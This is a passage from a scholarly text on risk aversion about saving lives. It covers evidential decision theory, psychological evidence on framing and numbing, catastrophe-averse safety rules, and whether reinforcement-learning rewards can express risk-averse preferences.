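Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that evidential decision theorists must be risk-neutral about moral choices. They judge an option by how likely each outcome is, given that they choose it, while causal decision theorists count only what the choice would bring about. The two disagree when a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that you would leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An evidentialist leaves the $1,000, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. A causal theorist takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed one.

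Wilkinson points out that many other people, perhaps in distant parts of the universe, face moral choices like ours and think much as we do. If the planner chooses G, she gains evidence that many of them also choose G. An evidentialist must consider this evidence, and someone who values lives impartially must care about the people those others save. So the planner is effectively choosing between a long series of S and a long series of G.

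The evidence can be weak. Suppose a million other planners face independent rescues, and her choosing G raises the probability that each of them does so from 50% to 50.1%. About a thousand more will then choose G, which saves about 10,000 more people on average. If she squares probabilities, the added uncertainty lowers the value she places on choosing G by only about 20 lives. Wilkinson's argument, unlike Zhao's, does not require her to follow a long-term plan, since a single choice is evidence about all the others.

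One objection is that when she notices her inclination towards G, she already learns how similar people will choose, so she learns nothing more by choosing. Wilkinson replies that people also resemble each other in how they act on their inclinations, and she learns how she acts on hers only by choosing. The argument also assumes that value adds up across distant people, and that her choice is not evidence that many others will do the opposite.

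The assumption that outcomes are independent is harder to defend. People who reason as we do are likely to share our ignorance, such as about whether a kind of rescue works. If success depends on a shared unknown, as it did with the new boat, even a million planners can all be wrong, and a planner who squares probabilities can still prefer S. Exponential utility favours S for any finite number of planners, even if their outcomes are independent. Wilkinson thinks there may be infinitely many planners, in which case the average result of each option is practically certain to equal its expected value. He also accepts that the argument can work in reverse, giving someone who is confident that a planner may choose S a reason to reject evidential decision theory.

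## How people choose when lives are at stake

Arguments about risk often appeal to what most people would choose, such as refusing a single bet or choosing the safe option in a single rescue. Psychologists have collected a lot of evidence about such choices when lives are at stake, but most of it comes from hypothetical questions, and small changes in wording can shift the majority from the safe option to the gamble.

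### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 of them. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a risk-neutral person would be indifferent between them, but 72% of the students chose A.

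Another 155 students read about programmes A and B described in terms of deaths and labelled C and D. Under C, 400 people would die. Under D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time, 78% chose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university staff and physicians.

Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports that his 1998 meta-analysis of about 30,000 participants found a difference of 0.31 standard deviations between the two wordings. A larger meta-analysis in 2018 estimated the difference at 0.52, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish only positive results. The Many Labs project, which counted every result, positive or not, found 0.60.

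The table shows the share of people who chose the sure option under each wording. The figures for 42 countries come from the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, and those for online workers and panel members from *Online panels in social science research*.

| Sample | Sure option, as lives saved | Sure option, as deaths | Most who could choose alike under both |
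|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the original study | 72% | 22% | 50% |
| More than 40 similar studies, combined | 63% | 41% | 78% |
| 42 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic | 66% | 37% | 70% |
| Workers on Mechanical Turk | 74% | 41% | 67% |
| Members of another online panel | 64% | 37% | 73% |

About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers had seen the problem before, but this did not change the size of the effect. Results differ somewhat by country. In Australia, 68% chose the sure option when it was described in terms of lives saved and 27% when it was described in terms of deaths, compared with 54% and 35% in the Czech Republic.

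The last column is calculated from the other two. Each person normally saw only one wording, so the studies do not show who would have switched. But if 72% choose the sure option under one wording and 22% under the other, at least half must change their choice with the wording. Those people's attitudes to risk do not depend only on how many people live. In the combined studies, as few as 22% may be switching, so many people may have stable attitudes. A majority for programme A shows only that most people are risk-averse about lives when the question mentions people saved.

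The problem is also weak evidence about how people would choose between S and G. Programme A saves as many people on average as its alternative, so someone who prefers certainty only when the averages are equal will choose A. S saves ten fewer people than G on average, and a person who chooses A might not accept that loss.

Even apart from the effects of wording, people's choices about deaths can conflict with expected utility theory. Tversky and Kahneman asked about another epidemic, and most people preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75, although the gamble loses 80 lives on average. When the chances were a tenth as large, most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. The two answers violate independence, as the choices in Allais's problem do, so no utility function over the number of deaths can explain both.

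In another version, the disease endangered people only if a particular virus carried it, and the chance of that was 10%. If it did, 75 people would die for certain under one programme, and under the other there was an 80% chance that 100 would die. The overall chances of these losses were again 10% and 8%, but people chose as they had when the loss of 75 lives was certain. They seem to have ignored the possibility that the virus was absent.

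### What "200 saved" means

The two wordings are equivalent only if programme A saves exactly 200 people. But "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader may take it to mean that at least 200 will live, so that A looks better than B on average. If the reader also takes "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will, programme C looks worse than D. Someone who is risk-neutral about lives could then choose A over B and D over C without inconsistency. The psychologist David Mandel has tested this explanation, which researchers call the lower-bounding hypothesis. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* points out that almost everyone who has used the problem has assumed that A and C are sure options.

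A speaker's wording can also carry information. Kühberger describes research suggesting that people tend to say how many were saved when the number is higher than they expected, so a listener may reasonably take "200 saved" as good news. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) uses the disease problem to argue that psychologists should not judge such choices only by whether the descriptions are logically equivalent.

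If incomplete descriptions cause the reversal, complete descriptions should remove it. When the political scientist James Druckman told people both that 200 would be saved and that 400 would die, the reversal disappeared. Several other studies found the same, but most had fewer than 100 participants for this comparison.

In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the test with 1,697 US adults. Each made four choices, about people threatened by a disease, crops in a drought, money in an investment and animals in a wildfire. In the disease case, 3,000 people were in danger and the gamble had a two-in-five chance of the better result. DeKay varied whether the description of each option included its good side, its bad side or both.

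With the usual incomplete descriptions, people took the gamble in 23.8% of choices about gains and 47.5% of choices about losses. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Completing the descriptions removed more than half of the gap between gains and losses. The remaining gap was too large to be chance, and it appeared whichever option came first and in three of the four topics. Ambiguity in "200 saved" can't explain the remaining gap, because the complete descriptions aren't ambiguous.

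DeKay also changed people's choices substantially without mentioning losses. When the sure option was described only by the people it would save and the gamble only by its chance of saving nobody, 11.3% gambled. When the sure option was described only by the people it would not save and the gamble only by its chance of saving everyone, 62.0% gambled. DeKay suggests that people react to how good or bad each phrase sounds, and that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved".

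These results offer some evidence of caution that doesn't depend on wording. When the options were fully described, people took the sure option in 75.0% of choices about gains and 65.1% of choices about losses. These shares must overlap, so if wording were the only difference between the groups, at least 40% of these choices would go to the sure option under either wording. But the figures pool lives with crops, money and animals, and the two options always had the same average outcome.

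### Value and probability

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with their 1979 prospect theory. In this theory, people see results as gains or losses from a reference point, much as the difference-making planner compares each option with a default. Each additional gain or loss counts for less the farther it is from that point, and losses count for more than gains. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, which are higher than small probabilities and lower than moderate and large ones. The reference point is 600 deaths when the question is about lives saved and zero deaths when it is about deaths.

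Prospect theory can therefore explain caution about lives in two ways: people may value each additional life saved less than the one before, and they may also distort the probabilities. Choices in the disease problem can't separate the two effects, but standard estimates from gambles on money suggest how much each contributes. According to Kühberger, Tversky and Kahneman later estimated that the value of a gain is proportional to its size raised to the power of 0.88. A well-known estimate by Richard Gonzalez and George Wu implies that the typical person treats a 0.5 chance as about 0.435.

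Neither the curve nor the distorted probability is enough on its own to favour S. With the curve alone, S scores 25.7 and G scores 28.8. With the distorted probability alone, G is worth 43.5 lives, more than the 40 that S saves. With both, G is worth about 38.8 lives, slightly fewer than the 40 that S saves, so the person chooses S. If we describe the rescue as 60 sure deaths against an even chance of 100, the same person chooses G, because 60 deaths seem more than half as bad as 100 and the even chance counts for less than half.

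These estimates may not carry over to lives. In one laboratory experiment that used prospect theory to compare attitudes to lives and money, people treated the two differently when losses were involved. People gave probabilities less weight in the decisions about lives. Oliver (2018) compared money with years of life gained from medical treatment. He found qualified support for the predicted reversal of risk attitudes between gains and losses when people put their own value on gambles over money.

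The most direct attempt to separate the two sources is *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations*. Its first set of experiments used hypothetical fires, air crashes and accidents at sea, and people tended to choose the risky rescue. Expected utility theory explains this only if each further death matters less than the one before. But people's willingness to save one more life did not fall significantly as the number in danger grew, which contradicts that explanation.

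A second set of experiments therefore measured how people distorted probabilities as well as how they valued deaths. For most participants, each further death counted for more than the one before. These values would have made them cautious, so their readiness to gamble must have come from how they treated the probabilities. This suggests that a person's choices between rescues can be a poor guide to how she values lives, even if she always sees the rescues described in the same way.

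A more recent study, *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), measures a curve over how good people's lives are, not how many people live. It involves chances as small as one in a million, so distorted probabilities could make a straight line look curved. When the researchers applied Gonzalez and Wu's typical weights, which treat one in a million as about 0.002, some 2,000 times too high, the pattern of results stayed similar but the estimated effect of inequality shrank. It shrank further with the weights of the most extreme person in Gonzalez and Wu's data. The researchers warn that these corrections are extrapolations, because nobody has measured how people weigh probabilities below 1%.

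### The declining weight of further lives

Researchers can also study the curve without gambles, by asking how much it matters to save a fixed number of people. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, expected people to respond to deaths as they do to brightness or loudness, where a fixed increase is harder to notice when the starting level is high. They called this psychophysical numbing.

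In one study, 54 undergraduates rated two programmes that would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera by providing clean water, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. They scored each one against programmes for jobs or roads, on a scale from −6 to +6, without comparing the two directly. The programme in the smaller camp averaged 0.45 and the one in the larger camp −0.20. When asked directly, 44% said that it was better to save the lives in the smaller camp, and 42% had no preference.

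In the second study, 162 students judged whether a small country should send a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to 93% of the small camps but only 59% of the large ones. These figures leave out the 17% of students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

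This study also varied the chance that a plane's purification system would work. One plane's system was certain to work and the other's had a 60% chance, which cuts the average number of people saved by two fifths. The average rating fell only from 5.67 to 5.33, and the share who would send the plane fell from 78% to 74%. Camp size affected the answers far more than the chance of success did, even though camp size made no difference to how many people the plane would save.

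In the third study, 165 students decided how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. They answered separately for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year, and 65% required more lives saved for the deadlier diseases. Among these students, the median requirement rose from 9,000 lives to 60,000 and then 100,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median was 100.

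The students then saw three treatments side by side. One saved 10,000 of the 15,000 people, another saved 15,000 of the 160,000, and the last saved 20,000 of the 290,000. More than 60% ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and about 16% ranked them by the proportion saved. So most of the students counted lives equally when the numbers were easy to compare, including many who had not done so a few minutes earlier.

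If the planner's preference for S came from numbing, she would also have to value saving 4,500 people in a small camp more than saving 4,500 in a large one. Many people reject that consequence once they see it, and Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues think they are right to, because a life is worth the same however many others are in danger. The experiments therefore don't support S as a choice for someone who values lives linearly.

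Numbing can also depend on the unit in which deaths are reported. In related work that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe, people's sense of how deadly a war was rose with the number of deaths to the power of 0.32, so a war with ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as deadly. When people saw the same totals as deaths per day, the power was 0.99, which is almost linear.

Later work has found similar patterns. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* cites several studies in which people became less willing to help the same number of victims as the total in need grew, and others in which compassion fell as the number of victims rose. Slovic (2024) argues in *Valuing life* that people vigorously protect a single life at risk but value the same life much less when it is one of many in a larger tragedy. In an article for the British Academy, Christopher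 Olivola attributes numbing to the death tolls that people are used to. Most deadly events kill few people, so we learn to notice differences between small numbers. If he is right, a medium-sized disaster should seem worse in a country that rarely has large ones, and the strength of people's reactions would be a poor guide to how bad it is.

### Limits on large accidents

Public safety rules often give extra weight to deaths in large accidents, which is the opposite of numbing. A proportional limit requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be ten times rarer, while a stricter kind of limit requires it to be a hundred times rarer. In the table, both limits are assumed to allow an accident with 10 deaths once in 1,000 years.

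| Deaths in the accident | Proportional limit | Average deaths per 1,000 years | Stricter limit | Average deaths per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 1,000 years | 10 | Once in 1,000 years | 10 |
| 100 | Once in 10,000 years | 10 | Once in 100,000 years | 1 |
| 1,000 | Once in 100,000 years | 10 | Once in 10 million years | 0.1 |

The proportional limit is risk-neutral, because it allows the same average number of deaths from accidents of every size. The stricter limit treats the harm of an accident as the square of the number of deaths. A planner who applied it to the rescue would score S at 60² = 3,600 and G at 100²/2 = 5,000. Since a lower score is better, she would choose S. She would even choose saving 30 people for sure over G, because it scores 70² = 4,900.

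The stricter limit can direct money away from where it would save the most people. A regulator who follows it treats the largest and smallest accidents in the table, each at its permitted frequency, as equally bad. She would pay the same amount to eliminate either, although eliminating the smallest would prevent a hundred times as many deaths on average.

One defence of giving large accidents extra weight is that they do further harm, for example by overwhelming hospitals or destroying a community. This is a good reason to count those harms, but they need not grow with the square of the number of deaths, and counting them doesn't require risk aversion about lives.

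The evidence is mixed for another defence of the stricter rule, that the public wants it. Most people in the disease problem preferred a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to 400 certain deaths, the opposite of trying to avoid a catastrophe. Most participants in the emergency experiments gave each additional death more weight than the last, as the stricter limit does, but still tended to choose the risky rescue.

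Even a clear public preference for avoiding rare disasters might come from people giving small probabilities too much weight. With Gonzalez and Wu's typical weights, a 1% chance counts as about 9%. Someone with these weights who values every life equally would accept nine sure deaths to avoid a 1% chance of a hundred deaths, which is one death on average. A regulator who respects how people value lives has no reason to copy that distortion. Kühberger's review gives a reason to be cautious about this explanation. The later form of prospect theory predicts that people become cautious about losses when the chances are small, but a meta-analysis of framing studies did not find this shift.

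### Equal risks and large accidents

People may also want a safety rule to share risks fairly. Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this wish conflicts with avoiding catastrophes. He proved that a regulator must be risk-seeking about the number of deaths if their utility depends only on that number and they prefer more equal individual risks when everything else is the same.

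A case with two people shows why. Suppose that Ann will die with probability *p* and Bob with probability *q*, independently of each other. If *u*(*n*) is the regulator's utility for *n* deaths, her expected utility is

*u*(0) + (*p* + *q*)[*u*(1) − *u*(0)] + *pq*[*u*(0) − 2*u*(1) + *u*(2)].

Moving risk from Ann to Bob without changing the total *p* + *q* changes only the last term. The product *pq* is largest when the two risks are equal, so the person choosing prefers equal risks only if the last bracket is positive. That means she prefers an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death.

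If Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe, exactly one person dies. If each instead has an independent 50% risk of death, there is a one-quarter chance that nobody dies and a one-quarter chance that both do. A regulator who minimises the expected square of the number of deaths gives Ann's certain death a score of 1 and the equal risks a score of 1.5, so she would choose Ann's certain death.

In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott tested how people compare the certain death of one person, not yet identified, in a population of *N* with an independent 1 in *N* risk of death for everyone. A majority showed an aversion to catastrophes, which favours the single certain death, rather than the preference for equity that Keeney described.

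With 100 people, the independent risks give about a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance of one death and a 26% chance of two or more. Both options average one death, and if the victim of the certain death is equally likely to be anyone, both give each person a 1% risk. So choosing one over the other doesn't lower anyone's chance of living, whereas choosing S lowers everyone's chance when a lottery picks the survivors. The choice also doesn't show that people are indifferent to fairness, because the certain death is already fair in advance.

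Keeney's conflict depends on a utility function that ignores who bears the risk. As in Diamond's example, a regulator who uses one can't prefer a coin toss that decides whether Ann or Bob dies to Ann's certain death, although exactly one person dies either way. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), a later paper by Keeney and Robert Winkler, includes both the fairness of the risks people face beforehand and the fairness of the deaths that follow in a utility model, along with the number of lives lost. A regulator can then prefer the toss to Ann's certain death without becoming risk-seeking about deaths.

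## The reward hypothesis and which preferences reward can express

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical objective set by its designers. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, often partly by chance. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Many designers discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

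In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that the hypothesis matters because, if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as the computer scientist John McCarthy held, and every goal amounts to maximising reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

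This objective is linear in the return. If the reward is the number of lives saved, each life adds one to the return no matter how many the agent has already saved, so the agent chooses G. A designer who wants the agent to choose S but still prefer more lives to fewer needs a reward signal that expresses both preferences.

### A curve on each step

The simplest idea is to take the square root of each step's reward. The agent then takes S, as the square-root planner did. But it adds up the square roots, which changes its ranking of runs that involve no risk. Suppose one run saves 64 people at the first step and nobody at the second, while another saves 25 at each. The agent scores the first run at 8 and the second at 10, so it prefers the second, which saves 14 fewer people without reducing any risk. The planner who gave up 19 lives for a wetland made the same mistake.

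The choice also depends on how the designer divides time into steps. If boats bring the survivors ashore in groups of ten and each group counts as a separate step, S gives a total reward of 4 × 3.16 = 12.6, while G gives 31.6 or nothing, an average of 15.8. The agent switches to G, although each option saves the same people with the same probability as before.

### A curve on the return

Taking the square root of the whole return avoids both problems, because a larger sure total always has a larger square root. But the best choice then depends on the past. Suppose that chance gives the agent a reward of either 0 or 10,000 at the start of a run, and that the agent then reaches a harbour where it can choose S or G. As with the square-root planner who had nobody or 10,000 people already safe, S is better after 0 and G is better after 10,000, even though the agent is in the same state both times.

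A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. If an agent maximises a sum of such rewards, what it collected earlier doesn't affect which choice at the harbour is best, so some policy that always makes the same choice there does as well as any other. Therefore no Markov reward can make the square-root policy better than every policy of this kind. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) likewise argue that risk-averse objectives are hard to express because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent already has.

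The designer can solve this by including the running total *T* of lives saved in the state. The reward for saving *r* more lives is then √(*T* + *r*) − √*T*. The first 40 lives earn 6.32 and the next 40 earn 2.62, for a total of √80 = 8.94. The same subtraction works for other curves, and *Highly Incremental* (2026) uses a running total in this way for any function that never decreases as the total reward grows.

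A running total takes far less memory than a full history. Over 100 rescues that each save 0, 40 or 100 people, the total can have about 500 values, while there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible histories.

If the designer discounts rewards, the running total needs a correction. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) uses a quantity called stock, which Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced in 2011. After each step, the agent adds the new reward to its stock and divides the result by γ. With γ = 0.9, an agent that saves 40 people and then 10 has a stock of 60.5, which is its discounted return of 49 divided by 0.81. After *t* steps, the final return is γ*ᵗ* times the sum of the stock and the discounted rewards still to come. When the agent takes the square root of the return, γ*ᵗ* becomes a factor that is the same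 for every option, so the agent doesn't need to know how many steps have passed.

The stock doesn't have to start at zero, so the designer must decide what counts as already saved. The planner faces the same problem in deciding whom to include in the total.

With this reward, the hundredth life earns much less than the first, as if the agent cared less about it. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7, like a word, means nothing by itself. It gets its meaning from the preferences it helps to represent. On this view, the small reward for the hundredth life only helps to represent a preference about gambles, and the agent still prefers 100 sure lives to 99. As before, this leaves open whether the agent values the hundredth life less or only dislikes risk.

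### A multiplier on the future

Exponential utility doesn't need a running total. If *r* is the reward at the current step and *R* is the sum of all later rewards, then

1 − exp(−*a*(*r* + *R*)) = [1 − exp(−*ar*)] + exp(−*ar*) × [1 − exp(−*aR*)].

The first bracket depends only on the current step, so it can serve as a new reward. The last bracket is the same utility function applied to the rest of the run, and the factor in front of it also depends only on the current step. With *a* = 0.01, saving 40 people earns a new reward of 0.330 and multiplies the utility of the later steps by 0.670. If the agent then saves 100 more, its total is 0.330 + 0.670 × 0.632 = 0.753, which is the exponential utility of 140 lives.

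The rewards the agent collected earlier therefore make no difference to its choice at the harbour, just as people who were already safe made no difference to the exponential planner. The multiplier can also be read as a probability. A risk-neutral agent that earned the new rewards, but whose run had a 33% chance of ending each time it saved 40 people, would make the same choices.

This reading fails when rewards are negative. If 20 lives are lost in a step, the new reward is −0.221 and the multiplier is 1.221, which can't be a probability. Ten such losses multiply the weight on all later rewards by about 7.4, and in an endless run the total may grow without limit. If every run has the same number of steps, the designer can avoid this by adding 20 to every reward, because adding a fixed amount to the total doesn't change an exponential agent's preferences. If the lengths differ, the addition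 favours longer runs.

Ordinary discounting causes a different problem. The return is now *r* + γ*R*, so the last bracket becomes 1 − exp(−*a*γ*R*). The agent's risk aversion is *a* at the current step, *a*γ at the next, *a*γ² at the one after, and so on. With *a* = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it would choose S now or one step from now. For a choice two steps away, its risk aversion is 0.0081, just below the 0.0082 needed to prefer S, so it plans to choose G. To follow this plan, it must keep track of time. If it re-evaluates its options when it reaches the choice, its risk aversion is 0.01 again and it chooses S. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) describes research combining exponential utility with discounting as relatively limited.

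### What counts as expressing a goal

Which goals reward can express depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is just one policy, with a fixed choice in every state, reward can trivially express it. The designer gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent follows the policy and −1 whenever it doesn't. This would produce an agent that chooses S, but only because the designer had already worked out that S was right.

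A goal could instead be a set of acceptable policies. Suppose an agent alternates between two stations, each of which has a rope and a net. The two policies that use different equipment at each station are acceptable, and the two that use the same equipment at both are not. With a Markov reward, the value of a policy is the sum of one number for its choice at the first station and another for its choice at the second. The values of the two acceptable policies therefore add up to the same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho restate a theorem from 2021 that every finite environment of the standard kind has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can pick out. The designer could again solve the problem by enlarging the state, this time to record what the agent used at the previous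 station.

Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank all policies correctly. In a complex environment an agent rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to distinguish between the imperfect policies that the agent might learn.

### The axioms behind the hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of gambles over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if the histories it produces are at least as good at every length from some point on. They let the discount depend on what has just happened, as the exponential multiplier does, but require it to lie between 0 and 1.

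If the ranking satisfies four of the expected utility axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), some utility function *u* over histories represents it. The designer could then define each step's reward as the resulting change in *u*. This makes the hypothesis true almost by definition, but the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

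Let *t* be a step, and let *A* and *B* be two possible continuations. If γ is 1, the axiom requires an even chance of "*t* and then *A*" or *B* to be exactly as good as an even chance of "*t* and then *B*" or *A*. The reasoning is that *t* happens with the same probability in both gambles, and the agent should not care which continuation follows it. Suppose that *t* saves 40 people, *A* saves 100 and *B* saves nobody. The agent must then be indifferent between an even chance of saving 140 people or none and an even chance of saving 40 or 100. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent, because both gambles save 70 people on average. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of lives saved scores them at 5.92 and 8.16, so it prefers the second.

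With other values of γ, the first outcome of each gamble has probability 1/(1 + γ) and the second γ/(1 + γ). For the exponential agent, γ is its multiplier after saving 40 people, 0.670, so the probabilities are about 60% and 40%, and both gambles have an expected utility of 0.451. No single value of γ works for the square-root agent, because its indifference would require a γ of 0.55 if *A* saves 100 people and 0.08 if *A* saves one.

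The theorem is that all five axioms hold exactly when there is a Markov reward *r* and a discount γ such that the utility of a step *t* followed by a history *h* is *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*). The proof that the axioms are sufficient is short. If we set the utility of the empty history to 0 and call the utility of the single step its reward, then applying the fifth axiom with *h* as one continuation and the empty history as the other gives the formula.

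Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already reached a similar formula from an axiom that is easier to interpret. This axiom, memorylessness, requires that if one future is at least as good as another, it remains so after any shared past that leads to the same state. Together with the expected utility axioms, it gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier, which may be greater than 1. They conclude that rewards alone may not be enough to express the preferences of an agent that can ignore its past. To remove the multiplier, they need a stronger axiom, additivity, which requires the ranking of futures and the differences in utility between them to stay the same whatever came before.

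Exponential utility satisfies memorylessness but not additivity. It therefore fits Bowling and colleagues' theorem when all rewards are zero or positive, but when some are negative it fits only Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's. Memorylessness about a running total is the same requirement as ignoring a fixed number of people who are already safe, and only linear and exponential functions meet it. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) reports that, without discounting, these are also the only utility functions of the return that have a Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it.

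Bowling and colleagues also consider a designer who sees more than the agent does. She can keep the running total *T* herself and give the agent a reward of √(*T* + *r*) − √*T* at each step. The square root is then consistent with Sutton's hypothesis, although the agent may still need to remember its total to choose well at the harbour.

### A fixed discount and a fixed set of states

Skalse and Abate give a much more negative answer. They consider an agent with a given set of states and a constant discount of at least 0.5. They prove that if two Markov rewards rank every possible infinite run in the same way, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. So no new reward can make the return equal a concave function of the old one, and they specifically rule out exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic functions. This doesn't contradict the result about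 exponential utility, because that result uses a discount that changes with the reward.

An example suggests why the theorem is true. With a discount of 0.5, collecting 40 at every step gives a return of 80. So does collecting 100 at steps 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11 and so on, and 0 at the others. Any other reward that ranks sure runs the same way must give these two sequences equal returns. If it gives 0 for saving nobody, it must make saving 40 people worth 0.4 times as much as saving 100. Under that reward, G is better than S in a single choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method finds the value of saving 40 people by comparing it with a chance of saving 100, and this argument uses delays in place of chances. A discount below 0.5 can leave gaps between the returns that sequences of 0 and 100 can reach, so this argument would not always work.

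The proof assumes that every sequence of states and actions is possible. If only one path leads to each state, the state already shows what the agent has collected, and a reward can express any curve. A single rescue meets this condition, so a reward of 6.32 for S and 10 for a successful G is enough. Skalse and Abate object that the designer must then know the environment in detail, although reinforcement learning is meant to let agents learn in unknown environments. The same reward could also produce different behaviour in another environment, as it did when the survivors came ashore in groups of ten.

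Skalse and Abate prove a parallel result for agents with several rewards. Suppose one reward measures Ann's welfare and another measures Bob's. A single Markov reward can replace both only if the objective ranks policies by a weighted sum of the two expected returns. A single reward therefore can't express the objective of raising whichever expected return is lower, except in special cases, such as when Ann's is never higher than Bob's. Skalse and Abate compare this to Harsanyi's theorem, but their premise covers only the gambles that policies in one environment can produce, while Harsanyi's covers every possible gamble.

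*The Reward Hypothesis is False* rejects the hypothesis on the basis of results of this kind, while Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor reject it. The disagreement is mostly about what the hypothesis means. Sutton's wording doesn't require the reward to depend only on the agent's existing states, or the discount to be constant. If the designer can add to the states and vary the discount, reward can express both the square root and exponential utility, and if she can't, it can express neither. The stricter reading is often the relevant one in practice because, as Skalse and Abate point out, most methods for learning a reward from people's judgments look for a Markov reward. If the people are risk-averse about totals, such a method starts from the wrong model, and more data will not fix that.

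### Preferences about what might have happened

Giving an agent a better memory doesn't help when its preferences depend on events that never occurred. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses 0 or 1. Suppose the penalty is three times the variance. If the agent always chooses 1, its average return is 1.5 and its variance is 0.25, for a score of 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its return is always 1, for a score of 1. So after receiving 1, it turns down another 1 because it could have received 0.

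Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of their fifth axiom and suggest recording more in the state. That is enough to produce the right policy in this environment, since the designer can reward the agent for finishing with exactly 1, but it doesn't capture the objective. If the first reward had been certain to be 1, the agent would have taken the second 1 and finished with 2 for sure. In both cases it has received 1 and faces the same choice, so its history can't explain the difference, which arises because the agent might have received 0 in the original case. The objective violates independence, and no reward that depends only on what has happened can express it in every environment.

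The planner who squares probabilities has the same problem. When the danger might pass, she planned to attempt G if it didn't, but when there was no chance of it passing, she chose S. To express both choices, a reward would have to depend on the chance that the danger would pass, even when it didn't.

Some instructions depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. Skalse and Abate give the example of telling an agent to always be able to return to where it started. In any one environment, a designer can penalise the states from which return is impossible. But they prove that no ordinary reward expresses this kind of instruction in every environment, because those states differ between environments.

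Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the reward hypothesis among the field's three dogmas, though they admit that the word is too harsh for it. One reason they doubt the hypothesis is that it requires the independence axiom, which they say rules out risk-sensitive objectives because of Allais's problem. Independence does rule out probability weighting, but it allows some kinds of risk aversion, such as maximizing expected utility with a square-root or exponential utility function. For these functions, the axiom about time is what prevents reward from expressing the preferences.

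They also doubt the completeness axiom. A reward function puts every experience on one scale, so it has to rank a walk on the beach against breakfast, or happiness against justice. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they point out that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. They recommend that designers learn what each axiom commits them to and stay open to other ways of describing goals. This doubt matters little for an agent that only chooses between S and G, where every outcome is a number of survivors. It is more serious for an agent that must also weigh lives against wetlands, because its designer has to choose an exchange rate even if she thinks none exists.

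## Risk-averse objectives in reinforcement learning

Most engineers who want a cautious agent leave the reward linear, so that each life saved still earns 1, but have the agent maximise a risk measure instead of the average return. A risk measure summarises the possible returns and their probabilities as a single number.

Putting the caution into the reward distorts choices that involve no risk. Taking the square root of each step's reward did this, and so does a penalty for failure. If the agent loses 30 points whenever a rescue saves nobody, G averages 35 points, so the agent takes S. But if people at two sites are in danger, the same agent would save one person at each site, for 2 points, instead of saving 30 at one site and nobody at the other, for 0 points.

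### Three measures

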